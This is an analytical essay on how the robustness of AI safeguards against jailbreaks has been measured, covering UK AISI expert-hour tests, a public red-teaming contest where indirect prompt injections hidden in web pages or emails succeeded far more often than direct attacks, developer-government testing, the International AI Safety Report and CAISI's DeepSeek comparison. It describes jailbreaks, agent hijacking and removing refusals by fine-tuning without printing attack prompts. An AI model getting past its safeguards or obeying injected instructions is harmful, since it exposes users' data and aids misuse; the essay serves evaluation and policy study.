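If every system eventually fails, a test that records only whether testers broke it cannot distinguish a strong safeguard from a weak one. Such a test would have given the two systems in UK AISI's comparison the same result. The time an expert needs to break a system is a rough measure of the effort an attack takes, and it can increase even while every system remains breakable. US AISI had suggested in November 2024 that future tests take this time into account.

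The UK AI Security Institute expected novices to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, but gave no figure. If a novice needed 20 times as long, the experts' 7 hours would become 140, or a little over nine weeks at 15 hours a week. Many people would give up before then, though a determined terrorist might not.

The measure also covers only the time needed to first discover a jailbreak. Someone who copies a finished one from a website skips almost all of the original 7 hours of work. The earlier system took only 10 minutes to jailbreak because other people had already found and published its weakness. The time a developer takes to notice and fix a jailbreak can therefore matter as much as the time an expert takes to find it.

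The 10-minute and 7-hour figures also don't account for accuracy, because UK AISI measured them by compliance alone. When the institute compared developers and types of request, it measured the time until experts had a jailbreak that met its test of accuracy as well as compliance.

### Where the safeguards stayed weak

UK AISI warned that progress could look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and requests one measures. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. The institute attributed this difference mainly to how much effort companies put into safeguards, but companies also choose which of their systems get the most advanced ones, so the same developer may sell both a well-protected model and a poorly protected one.

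The same model could also be harder to jailbreak for one type of request than for another. UK AISI's experts took much longer to find a jailbreak for biological misuse than for other requests to the same model. One reason is that a company may build a monitoring program to recognise only one type of misuse. A program that monitors for biological misuse can let through an undisguised request for help with fraud.

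Another reason is that some dangerous requests closely resemble ordinary work. In a later account of its cyber safeguards, Anthropic listed breaking into systems and developing exploits among the normal duties of security professionals, who do this to find weaknesses, with the owner's permission. Their requests may look the same as an attacker's. But few customers have an innocent need for detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, so a developer can block such requests more aggressively without losing much business.

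Protection could be uneven even within a single type of misuse. UK AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

Open-weight models were among the quickest to break, as expected, because attackers can switch off the monitoring. More surprisingly, closed models broke about as quickly when their developers were less careful or the type of request was less protected. A model whose developer keeps the weights secret but neglects safeguards may therefore be little harder to jailbreak than one with published weights, although the developer can still repair it later. Closed models can also become more vulnerable when a developer lets customers fine-tune them or sells access through an interface that lacks some of the usual safeguards.

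### The Agent Security Challenge

UK AISI reported a weak relationship between capability and robustness (R² = 0.097), based on data from a public competition. Researchers at UK AISI and Gray Swan AI, a company that runs red-teaming contests, described the competition in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

The contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and offered $171,800 in prizes. Contestants attacked AI agents built on 22 models from eight developers, without knowing which model they faced. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings, with simulated tools and explicit rules about what they could do. Contestants tried to make the agents leak private information, pursue forbidden objectives, produce prohibited content such as malicious code, or take prohibited actions. An automated system judged the attempts first, and experts from the British and American institutes could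 review the result if a contestant appealed.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded:

62,000 ÷ 1,800,000 ≈ 3.4%.

The organisers reported a higher average success rate, 12.7%, because they divided the successes by the number of user sessions, and a session could presumably contain several attempts. Most attacks failed by either measure, but contestants repeatedly succeeded against every model and for every target behaviour.

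The average combines two kinds of attack with very different success rates. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions. Indirect prompt injections, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, succeeded in 27.1%. Indirect injections often target the user, whose data the agent might leak, whereas in a jailbreak for weapons advice the user is the attacker.

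The researchers then selected 4,700 of the most effective attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single attempt made the models break their rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours. After ten attempts, the figure for most models was close to 100%. Attacks that worked on robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses.

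To study the effect of capability, the researchers compared each model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with the average success rate of attacks carried over from other models. Attacks succeeded slightly less often on more capable models, with an R² of 0.097, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.31. With only about 20 models, many of them closely related, chance could easily produce a correlation of this size, and the sample is too small to rule out a moderately strong link.

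Comparisons between individual models are stronger evidence that greater capability does not reliably make a model harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but was not correspondingly harder to attack. Giving models more time to reason before answering also had inconsistent effects. It helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

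These results apply mainly to agents like those in the contest, which worked in areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support. They are weaker evidence about safeguards against biological misuse, on which some developers had worked much harder. The UK AI Security Institute did identify one way greater capability could make any system easier to attack. If the main model can interpret a message that its weaker monitoring program cannot, the monitor may let a harmful exchange through.

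Gray Swan has run further public contests with UK AISI since late 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), these test indirect prompt injection, so they will not show whether chatbots have become more resistant to people seeking weapons advice.

### What the developers changed

UK AISI credited the progress in biology to several companies that had added layers of protection and worked harder to find and fix universal jailbreaks. One new layer it cited was OpenAI's "deliberative alignment," which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Another was Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, monitoring programs that check users' requests and the model's answers against written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

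In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections aimed at CBRN weapons. In July OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biological capability, which required stronger safeguards under OpenAI's own rules. Both companies acted as a precaution. Their rules tied stronger protection to this danger, which probably helps explain why safeguards improved so much more in biology than elsewhere.

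Government testers attacked the new defences while Anthropic and OpenAI were still building them. Both companies published accounts of this work on 12 September 2025, in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) and *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (OpenAI, 2025). The accounts describe much closer cooperation than the short pre-release tests of 2024. OpenAI's staff met UK AISI's testers about once a week from May to August, and Anthropic kept daily communication channels open at critical times.

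Both companies gave the testers unreleased versions of their safeguards, models with some or all protections removed, and internal rules on what the models should refuse. Anthropic also showed them its classifiers' scores in real time, so they could tell whether changing an attack had brought it closer to succeeding. OpenAI showed UK AISI the written reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

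Anthropic wrote that government red-teamers found a range of vulnerabilities in its classifiers before and after release. After one universal jailbreak, the company restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. The testers also built an automated system that turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned the monitoring models, which OpenAI retrained and then tested against the jailbreaks UK AISI had found. Others concerned ordinary configuration faults in OpenAI's products that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Testing the model alone would have missed these.

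According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the full set of safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak then required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings in the monitoring system. If bans had been enabled, an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing, but one who could keep opening new accounts might have continued.

Testers with special access, who can study the defences and never get banned, should find a jailbreak sooner than an equally skilled outsider, so the hours they take are likely to understate the work an outsider would face. Differences in access also make companies harder to compare, because a company that gives testers more help may look less secure than one that gives them less.

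In July, working for OpenAI, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent and combined them with an attack on the AI itself. The combined attack worked about half the time, and it could have let an attacker take over the computer session the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. This was an important security failure, but it is not evidence about safeguards against misuse, because the user would have been the victim.

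Both companies chose which details to publish and had an interest in describing the outcome as a success. The institutes endorsed the companies' accounts without adding findings of their own. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to the two companies' posts and confirms that the testers relied on non-public tools and information. NIST also refers readers to the posts and says they describe concrete improvements resulting from CAISI's work.

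### Tests in 2026

The figures in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* describe models released up to October 2025, and both attacks and defences have changed since then. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This makes expert time harder to use as a measure, because a person may spend a few hours setting up a search that a computer then runs.

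UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in spring 2026. According to OpenAI, the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but UK AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem.

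Six hours is close to the time UK AISI needed to jailbreak the stronger system for biological misuse in its 2025 comparison. This may be progress, since cybersecurity had been less well protected than biology, but UK AISI has published no earlier cyber figure in hours for comparison. The jailbreak also gave access to much more capability than a similar one would have a year earlier. In 2025 UK AISI tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level cyber tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of them at least once in five attempts.

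Anthropic claimed a better result in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different levels of protection. According to Quartz (2026), the company said that the US government, UK AISI and other organisations had red-teamed the models for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. If so, UK AISI's statement that it had found one for every system no longer held by mid-2026. Thousands of hours without success is much stronger evidence than a single long test, though the total covers several organisations and Anthropic did not say how long each had spent.

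| System | Type of request | Expert effort | Universal jailbreak found? | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system in the 2025 comparison | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | Yes | UK AI Security Institute |
| Later system in the 2025 comparison | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | Yes | UK AI Security Institute |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyber misuse | 6 hours | Yes | OpenAI |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | Not specified | Thousands of hours, several organisations | No | Anthropic, via Quartz |

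Amazon researchers soon found a narrower jailbreak of Fable 5 that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. In response, the US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, three days after their release. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

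Anthropic then proposed a scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different offensive tasks it works on, how easily somebody can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak mainly affects the last score. A jailbreak that took weeks to find could still score low overall if it gave attackers only what other models already provided.

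Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw when no other tool could would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

The most recent figures come from the companies. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request not refused counts as compliance, the compliance rate fell from 41% to 8.5%. The same month, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. This claim is weaker than its June claim about Fable 5, because a universal jailbreak could fall below the critical level if it was difficult to obtain or use.

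## What did the International AI Safety Report conclude about safeguards?

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published that January, covered research on general-purpose AI as a whole, including academic and company studies of jailbreaks, whereas UK AISI and the companies measured the safeguards of particular models. Countries had agreed at Bletchley to support the report, and 96 experts contributed to it under Yoshua Bengio. Thirty governments, including those of China and the United States, nominated members of its advisory panel, along with the EU, the United Nations and the OECD.

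The experts had full discretion over the content, but their task was to inform policy without recommending any. A government could therefore accept their account of safeguards without committing to anything. The report also carries a disclaimer that it does not represent any government's views.

The experts worked closely with some of the organisations whose work they were assessing. UK AISI provided part of the secretariat, and the report's reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Outside reviewers catch mistakes but can also press for gentler wording. If any company did so here, it had little effect on the passages about jailbreaks.

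### The judgement on safeguards

The International AI Safety Report found some progress in making models safer through training. But its central finding, as worded in the executive summary, was that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". The chapter on training uses "actions" instead of "outputs", which also fits AI agents.

The sentence covers only training, meaning methods that change the model itself. The experts separately assessed the monitoring programs and account bans that a company adds around a model, and judged them less harshly. The standard is also high, since a safeguard that does not reliably prevent harm can still stop most of the people who try to get past it.

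The International AI Safety Report concluded that adversarial training helps only to a limited extent. There are far too many possible inputs to search thoroughly, and attackers could still find new ways through with "low to moderate effort". Models trained this way remained vulnerable, especially to inputs that included images.

Refusal training had similar weaknesses. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten examples of harmful text could undo its safeguards. Some models that refused a harmful request in conversation still behaved harmfully when they worked as agents, so refusals in conversation were weak evidence that an agent built on the same model would be safe.

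The experts also considered "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training. They found that current methods often suppress the knowledge without removing it. This affects capability tests as well as safeguards, because a model may appear to lack a dangerous skill that somebody can later reactivate. Even if unlearning worked perfectly, a model might piece the skill together from harmless knowledge it kept.

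The International AI Safety Report was more positive about monitoring. Many monitoring techniques are simple and work well in typical use, and layering them improves safety but adds costs and delays. But moderately skilled users could often get around them, and scientists did not yet have a thorough quantitative understanding of how well they work in practice. Human reviewers can help where the stakes are high, but they cannot read every exchange in a chat application with millions of users.

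One result suggested that a developer who can't prevent every jailbreak might still limit the damage by noticing new ones quickly. In a study by Peng and colleagues (2024), a system that had seen a single example of an attack then blocked more than 95% of attacks of the same kind. The experts called this research preliminary. They were not supposed to recommend policies, but they came very close when they wrote that "requiring live monitoring, response, and adversarial training mitigations" on potentially dangerous systems was critical for reducing the damage from misuse.

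### How strong was the evidence?

The International AI Safety Report stated that users had consistently circumvented the safeguards of leading models "with relative ease". It cited 16 works on jailbreaks for this claim and another 18 on simple modifications to the model, such as fine-tuning. At least seven of the jailbreak works were preprints, which may not have been peer reviewed. The report's experts accepted preprints that met other standards of quality because the field was moving quickly.

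The International AI Safety Report describes how users found ways past the safety training of OpenAI's o1 within days of its release in September 2024. Within three weeks of the release, researchers had publicised a method that reliably jailbroke it.

This evidence supports the central judgement well. One successful attack is enough to show that a method does not reliably prevent unsafe outputs, and these works describe many successful attacks on many models. They are weaker evidence of how much effort an attack takes. Successful attacks are more likely to be published than failed attempts, so the literature probably makes jailbreaking look easier than it is. The experts gave no overall success rate or number of hours to support "low to moderate effort". UK AISI's later measurements of how long attacks took experts suggest that the phrase was fair for many models but would soon be wrong for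 the best-defended ones.

Some members of the writing group were assessing evidence they had helped produce. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich had co-written one of the 16 works on jailbreaks, and Mantas Mazeika of the University of Illinois was the first author of HarmBench, the question set that the British and American institutes used in 2024. This is common in scientific assessments, since the people best able to judge a field usually work in it.

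The International AI Safety Report discussed another weakness in the evidence from red-teaming. It cited Feffer and colleagues (2024), who found that companies' red-teaming differs in who takes part, what tools and access they have, and what happens to the results. All of these can affect which flaws a team finds, so failure to find a jailbreak is poor evidence that none exists, and companies' results are hard to compare.

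The experts were much less certain about real-world effects, and wrote that it was unclear how widely people used jailbreaks to cause harm outside research. This is a large gap for a government worried about weapons, because almost all the evidence came from people who did not intend to use the answers they got from the models.

### Biological, chemical and cyber capability

The experts assessed dangerous capabilities in separate chapters and found the clearest increase in biology. Evaluators preferred o1's plans for reproducing known biological threats to plans by experts with PhDs 72% of the time. Some of o1's plans contained details the evaluators could not find online. OpenAI responded by raising its assessment of the model's biological risk from "low" to "medium".

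| Test | Earlier model | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about releasing a biological weapon, answered correctly | 15% | 80% |
| Laboratory instructions preferred to those written by people with PhDs | 55% | 80% |
| Accuracy in identifying errors in laboratory plans | 57% | 73% |
| Software vulnerabilities found in a US government-sponsored contest | 21% | 79% |
| OpenAI's hacking puzzles at high-school level | 20% | 43% |

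The first three rows come from OpenAI's own tests, and outsiders could not see the details of some of them. OpenAI had also not tested whether o1 helped novices. The experts noted that nobody had published a test of how well novices perform in a laboratory with a model's help, and that the instructions models gave often left out crucial safety information. Somebody with a good plan would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Much of the other evidence is classified, including what governments know about who wants such weapons and where they get stuck.

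On chemical weapons, the experts reported that researchers had taken design tools meant to make compounds less toxic and used them to make compounds more toxic. They considered nuclear and radiological weapons a smaller concern because the materials are hard to obtain.

The report's findings on cyberattacks were more mixed. AI systems had found and exploited vulnerabilities in real open-source software, and a Google system had discovered a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program whose developers then fixed it. State-sponsored hackers were using models to translate technical papers, study published vulnerabilities and correct errors in their code. But models working without guidance could not solve hacking puzzles that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. The experts could not tell whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. They thought it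 would favour attackers if it automated attacks but not the matching defences, or if hospitals and small firms could not afford the tools their attackers had.

These figures were already becoming outdated when the report appeared. The experts had stopped collecting evidence on 5 December 2024. Bengio added a note warning that AI had become more capable since they finished writing, citing o3, a newer OpenAI model with much stronger early results in programming and scientific reasoning.

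### The missing link between capability and safeguards

A security official would want to know what a particular attacker could obtain by jailbreaking a particular model. The *International AI Safety Report* contains most of the information needed to answer this but does not combine it. Its chapters on weapons and cyberattacks refer readers to those on training and monitoring, which describe jailbreaks in general and do not return to the biology results.

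The experts pointed out that evaluators need a version of a model that does not refuse to measure its dangerous capabilities. The biology figures for o1 therefore do not show what a customer could get by jailbreaking it, and the studies of jailbreaks mostly do not test whether the answers would help anyone make a weapon. The UK AI Security Institute later required a strong jailbreak to extract answers nearly as good as those the model gives when it does not refuse, which was one way to close the gap between these two kinds of evidence.

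The International AI Safety Report did connect capability and safeguards for specialised models trained on biological or chemical data. It explained that a chatbot's content filter does not transfer easily to a tool that designs proteins, because nobody can easily list the dangerous designs and some of them may also be useful as medicines. Many of these tools are also open-weight. Some developers had left pathogen data out of training, but other people later undid that safeguard by fine-tuning such models on viral sequences for beneficial purposes.

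The International AI Safety Report judged that attackers had the advantage over defenders in late 2024. But both sides were learning to use knowledge of a model's internal workings, which attackers cannot see when the developer keeps the weights secret. If that knowledge became more important, the report predicted, developers of closed models might gain the advantage.

### How the judgement changed between editions

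The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), published that May in time for the Seoul summit, described research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science". At that time, laboratory plans written with a language model were not significantly better than plans people could put together from the internet. Eight months later, evaluators preferred o1's instructions to instructions written by trained scientists.

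The experts' judgement on safeguards changed much less over those eight months. Attackers and defenders had both improved, and the experts wrote in January that the advantage "remains with attackers". The case for concern had become stronger mainly because a jailbreak could now give access to more dangerous capabilities.

By autumn 2025 the field was moving too fast for an annual report, so Bengio's group began publishing shorter updates. The first, on 15 October, covered capabilities and their risks, and the second, on 25 November, covered safeguards and risk management, as AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) announced.

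Bengio's foreword to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) was more measured than the January judgement. He credited developers with "tangible progress" in training safer models and monitoring their outputs, but wrote that it was often uncertain how well current measures prevented harm and that their effectiveness varied with time and application. This fits the uneven results of UK AISI's tests. It is also consistent with the January judgement, since UK AISI was still breaking every system it tested, but a single verdict on all safeguards had become less informative.

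The next full edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it gave more space to dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the experts found that tests before release do not always predict how a model behaves afterwards. They concluded that layered safeguards would be necessary, along with measures to help society withstand attacks, such as better detection tools and stronger institutions. The emphasis had changed since the January 2025 edition, whose central sentence was about the limits of training.

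### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report argued that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI can advance faster than researchers can establish its risks. A government that acts early may impose measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If it waits for stronger evidence, a sudden advance may leave it unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent. The report gave the example of students using AI to cheat in schools and universities, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

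The choice can be written as a simple comparison, although the experts did not do so. Suppose a government is deciding whether to require a safeguard now. Acting early is worthwhile if

p × e × D > C,

where *p* is the probability that the danger arrives before clear evidence of it does, *e* is the share of the harm that the safeguard would prevent, *D* is the size of the harm and *C* is the cost of the safeguard. With a 2% chance of harm worth £1 billion and a safeguard that prevents 60% of it, the expected benefit is £12 million, so a cost of £10 million is justified. If jailbreaks reduce the safeguard's effectiveness to 40%, the benefit falls to £8 million and the measure is no longer worth its cost.

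A measure is "unnecessary" if the danger never occurs and "ineffective" if *e* is close to zero. The two uncertainties also call for different research. Red-teamers can learn something about *e* within days of a model's release, as they did with o1. Learning about *p* and *D* takes uplift studies and intelligence about attackers, which are slower and often secret. A government that waits may therefore soon know that a safeguard is weak, but not whether anyone dangerous will exploit the weakness.

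The comparison leaves out what a government might learn by waiting, which favours delay. It also ignores that some steps can't be undone, which is a reason for caution. For example, nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. The experts thought early-warning systems might ease the dilemma. In some of these systems, a company or government chooses protections in advance and applies them when new evidence of danger appears. Others require a developer to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model.

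In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues warned that acting early could lead to "entrenching ineffective interventions". The previous edition had warned only that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. The new wording better describes the risk with safeguards, because a rule that requires a particular type of filter may stay in force, and keep companies spending money on that filter, long after attackers have learned to get past it.

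## What changed when governments moved from “safety” to “security” in 2025?

The *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, days after a change of government in the United States. On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through a general order against his predecessor's "harmful" actions (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models on many tests. American officials soon used jailbreaks to compare the two countries' models.

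The revocation ended companies' duty to report their red-team results and mitigations. It also dropped the order's other concerns. Biden had listed fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, job losses and weaker competition alongside national security in the order's opening clause.

CBRN and cyber testing could continue because US AISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntary. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, reports that the institute tested R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed in the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them.

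### The British institute's new name

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office.

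Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the division of labour in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Other programmes in his department would deal with bias. The institute would still study dangers from the models themselves as well as from misuse, so loss of control stayed on its agenda. He had also told it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

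eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called this a significant departure from the institute's original mandate, while Kyle insisted that its work "won't change". Both descriptions are partly right. The mandate of 2023 had included social harms such as bias and misinformation. But the model tests that the institute published in 2024 concerned chemistry, biology, computer security, AI agents and safeguards, so the government was mostly dropping a subject that those tests had not covered. For anyone interested in jailbreaks, the main change was the extra attention to ordinary crime.

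The AI Now Institute is a research group critical of the large technology companies. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) presented the UK institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of AI, which carry security risks of their own. Kyle described the partnership more narrowly, as a way to assess whether advanced models have scientific abilities that could be used for harm.

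### From US AISI to CAISI

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he kept the testing and told CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That summer, CAISI's staff were red-teaming OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards.

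Lutnick also gave CAISI work on subjects that had little to do with misuse. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists these subjects as the state of international competition in AI, the spread of foreign models, and the vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" that might come with those models.

In July the White House published its *AI Action Plan*, which presented the administration's AI policy as a way to win "a race to achieve global dominance". The plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks. It kept government evaluation of frontier models for cyber and CBRN risks and extended it to explosives. It also directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them.

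The two governments had dropped similar subjects and kept similar tests, but they meant somewhat different things by "security". In Britain the word mainly meant protecting the public from people who misuse AI. The Congressional Research Service, writing about American policy, gives the example of protecting AI itself from cyberattacks. CAISI's new instructions added protection from AI made by rival countries.

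### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared three of the company's models (R1, a later version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss was open-weight. The 19 benchmarks covered capability, cost, security and censorship.

CAISI tested jailbreak resistance by sending the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528, which NIST calls DeepSeek's most secure model, answered 94% of them, while the American reference models answered 8%. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models, probably because Ticong counted a different set of models or requests.

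NIST also reported that agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions that pulled them away from the user's task. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) highlighted this figure, which measures hijacking rather than misuse.

A gap of 86 percentage points is too large to blame on small samples or a careless grader, but its implications for national security are less obvious. The requests that Just Security describes were for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds, not with CBRN weapons. The percentages also measure only how often the models complied. And a specialist may still jailbreak, in an afternoon, a model that resists a well-known technique 92% of the time. CAISI used a common technique, whereas the UK AI Security Institute's experts searched for new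 ones and were still finding universal jailbreaks in every system they tested that year.

DeepSeek's models were also weaker at the tasks a hacker would want help with. CAISI published the cyber scores again in December 2025, in an evaluation of another Chinese model:

| Model | Cybench (hacking puzzles) | CVE-Bench (known software flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.5% | 65.6% |
| gpt-oss | 49.5% | 42.2% |
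| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 35.5% | 36.0% |

Anyone could download gpt-oss, and a skilled attacker could train away its refusals to get a somewhat better hacking assistant than a jailbroken DeepSeek model. On these scores, DeepSeek's weak safeguards added little risk from skilled attackers. They added more from people who could copy a public jailbreak but didn't know how to modify a model.

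### A contest between countries

When the British and American institutes tested Claude in 2024, they noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses and warned against treating the results as a verdict. Lutnick, by contrast, described the DeepSeek evaluation as one of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates". He concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed the phrase "adversary AI" to the report itself, although NIST's announcement attributes it to Lutnick. Axios quoted a supporter of the evaluation as saying it confirmed that Chinese models were "easier to subvert".

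Jailbreak resistance is an attractive measure for this purpose because it yields a single percentage, does not require officials to reveal anything about weapons, and in 2025 favoured the American companies by a wide margin. The gap was narrower on price and general ability. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, and the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks.

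The technology company Cisco had already made the comparison early in 2025. It ran an automatic jailbreaking method on 50 HarmBench prompts and succeeded every time against R1, but only 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1, SecurityWeek reported. Success rates against the other models ranged from 36% to 96%. The highest of these was against Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, so the results did not divide neatly by country.

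*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cited Cisco's work and said that OpenAI's GPT-4o had blocked 86% of the harmful prompts. That would mean 14% of the attacks succeeded, a lower rate than any SecurityWeek reported. CSIS seems to have reversed the figure, which was the share of attacks that succeeded. Its version made a leading American model look safe when that model had done only moderately better than DeepSeek's.

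US AISI's work also suggests that the American lead was recent. In November 2024 it found that public jailbreaks got the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer most harmful requests. That test used different attacks and questions from the September 2025 one, so the results can't be compared directly. But much of the gap in September 2025 probably came from what American companies had spent on safeguards over the previous ten months, and a Chinese company could spend the same amount.

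### Was the comparison fair?

The fiercest objection came from Eric Hartford, a developer who makes models without refusals and so has an interest in the matter. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He accepted that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak, which he attributed to the company spending less on safety training. But he objected that CAISI had not tested early American models, or other open models such as Llama, Mistral and Falcon, which he expected to do just as badly. He also complained that CAISI had relied partly on private benchmarks that outsiders could not check.

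CAISI did include one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, which Hartford called "hilariously easy to jailbreak". If Ticong's range of 5% to 12% covers each American model separately, gpt-oss resisted this technique well, and open models need not have weak safeguards. One model is still weak evidence about American open-weight AI in general, and Cisco's result for Llama supports Hartford. There is good reason to keep test questions private, because developers can train their models on public ones, but readers then have to trust an agency whose minister had announced the winner.

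A harder problem is that open and closed models reach users in different forms. According to Ticong, CAISI ran the weights itself instead of going through the developers' services. It could have done this only with the open-weight models, since OpenAI and Anthropic keep the other models' weights secret. CAISI therefore tested DeepSeek's models without any filters that DeepSeek might apply in its own app.

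CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was more explicit about this. CAISI tested the American models' safeguards as the public receives them, with classifiers on where the developer had configured them. It tested the Chinese models as users would run them on their own computers, with no added filters. It acknowledged that testing through the Chinese companies' own services might have produced different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations".

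The comparison is fair for a study of misuse, because an attacker can choose between a filtered American service and an unfiltered Chinese download. If anything, it makes the Chinese models look safer than they are, because an attacker with the weights can remove the refusals altogether. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound for that reason. The comparison is not a fair way to judge how responsible the developers are, since it sets one company's whole service against another's bare model. It is also a poor guide for a business that plans to host an open model. Hartford advises such a business to add a separate program that screens requests and answers, and CAISI did not test that arrangement.

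CAISI does not seem to have answered the charge of bias directly, but its later publications are some evidence against it. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, the reverse of its 2025 finding on price. CAISI also placed the model about eight months behind the American frontier.

### Later tests of Chinese models

Neither that evaluation nor the December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking tested safeguards. CAISI returned to safeguards in its July 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2, which it considered probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

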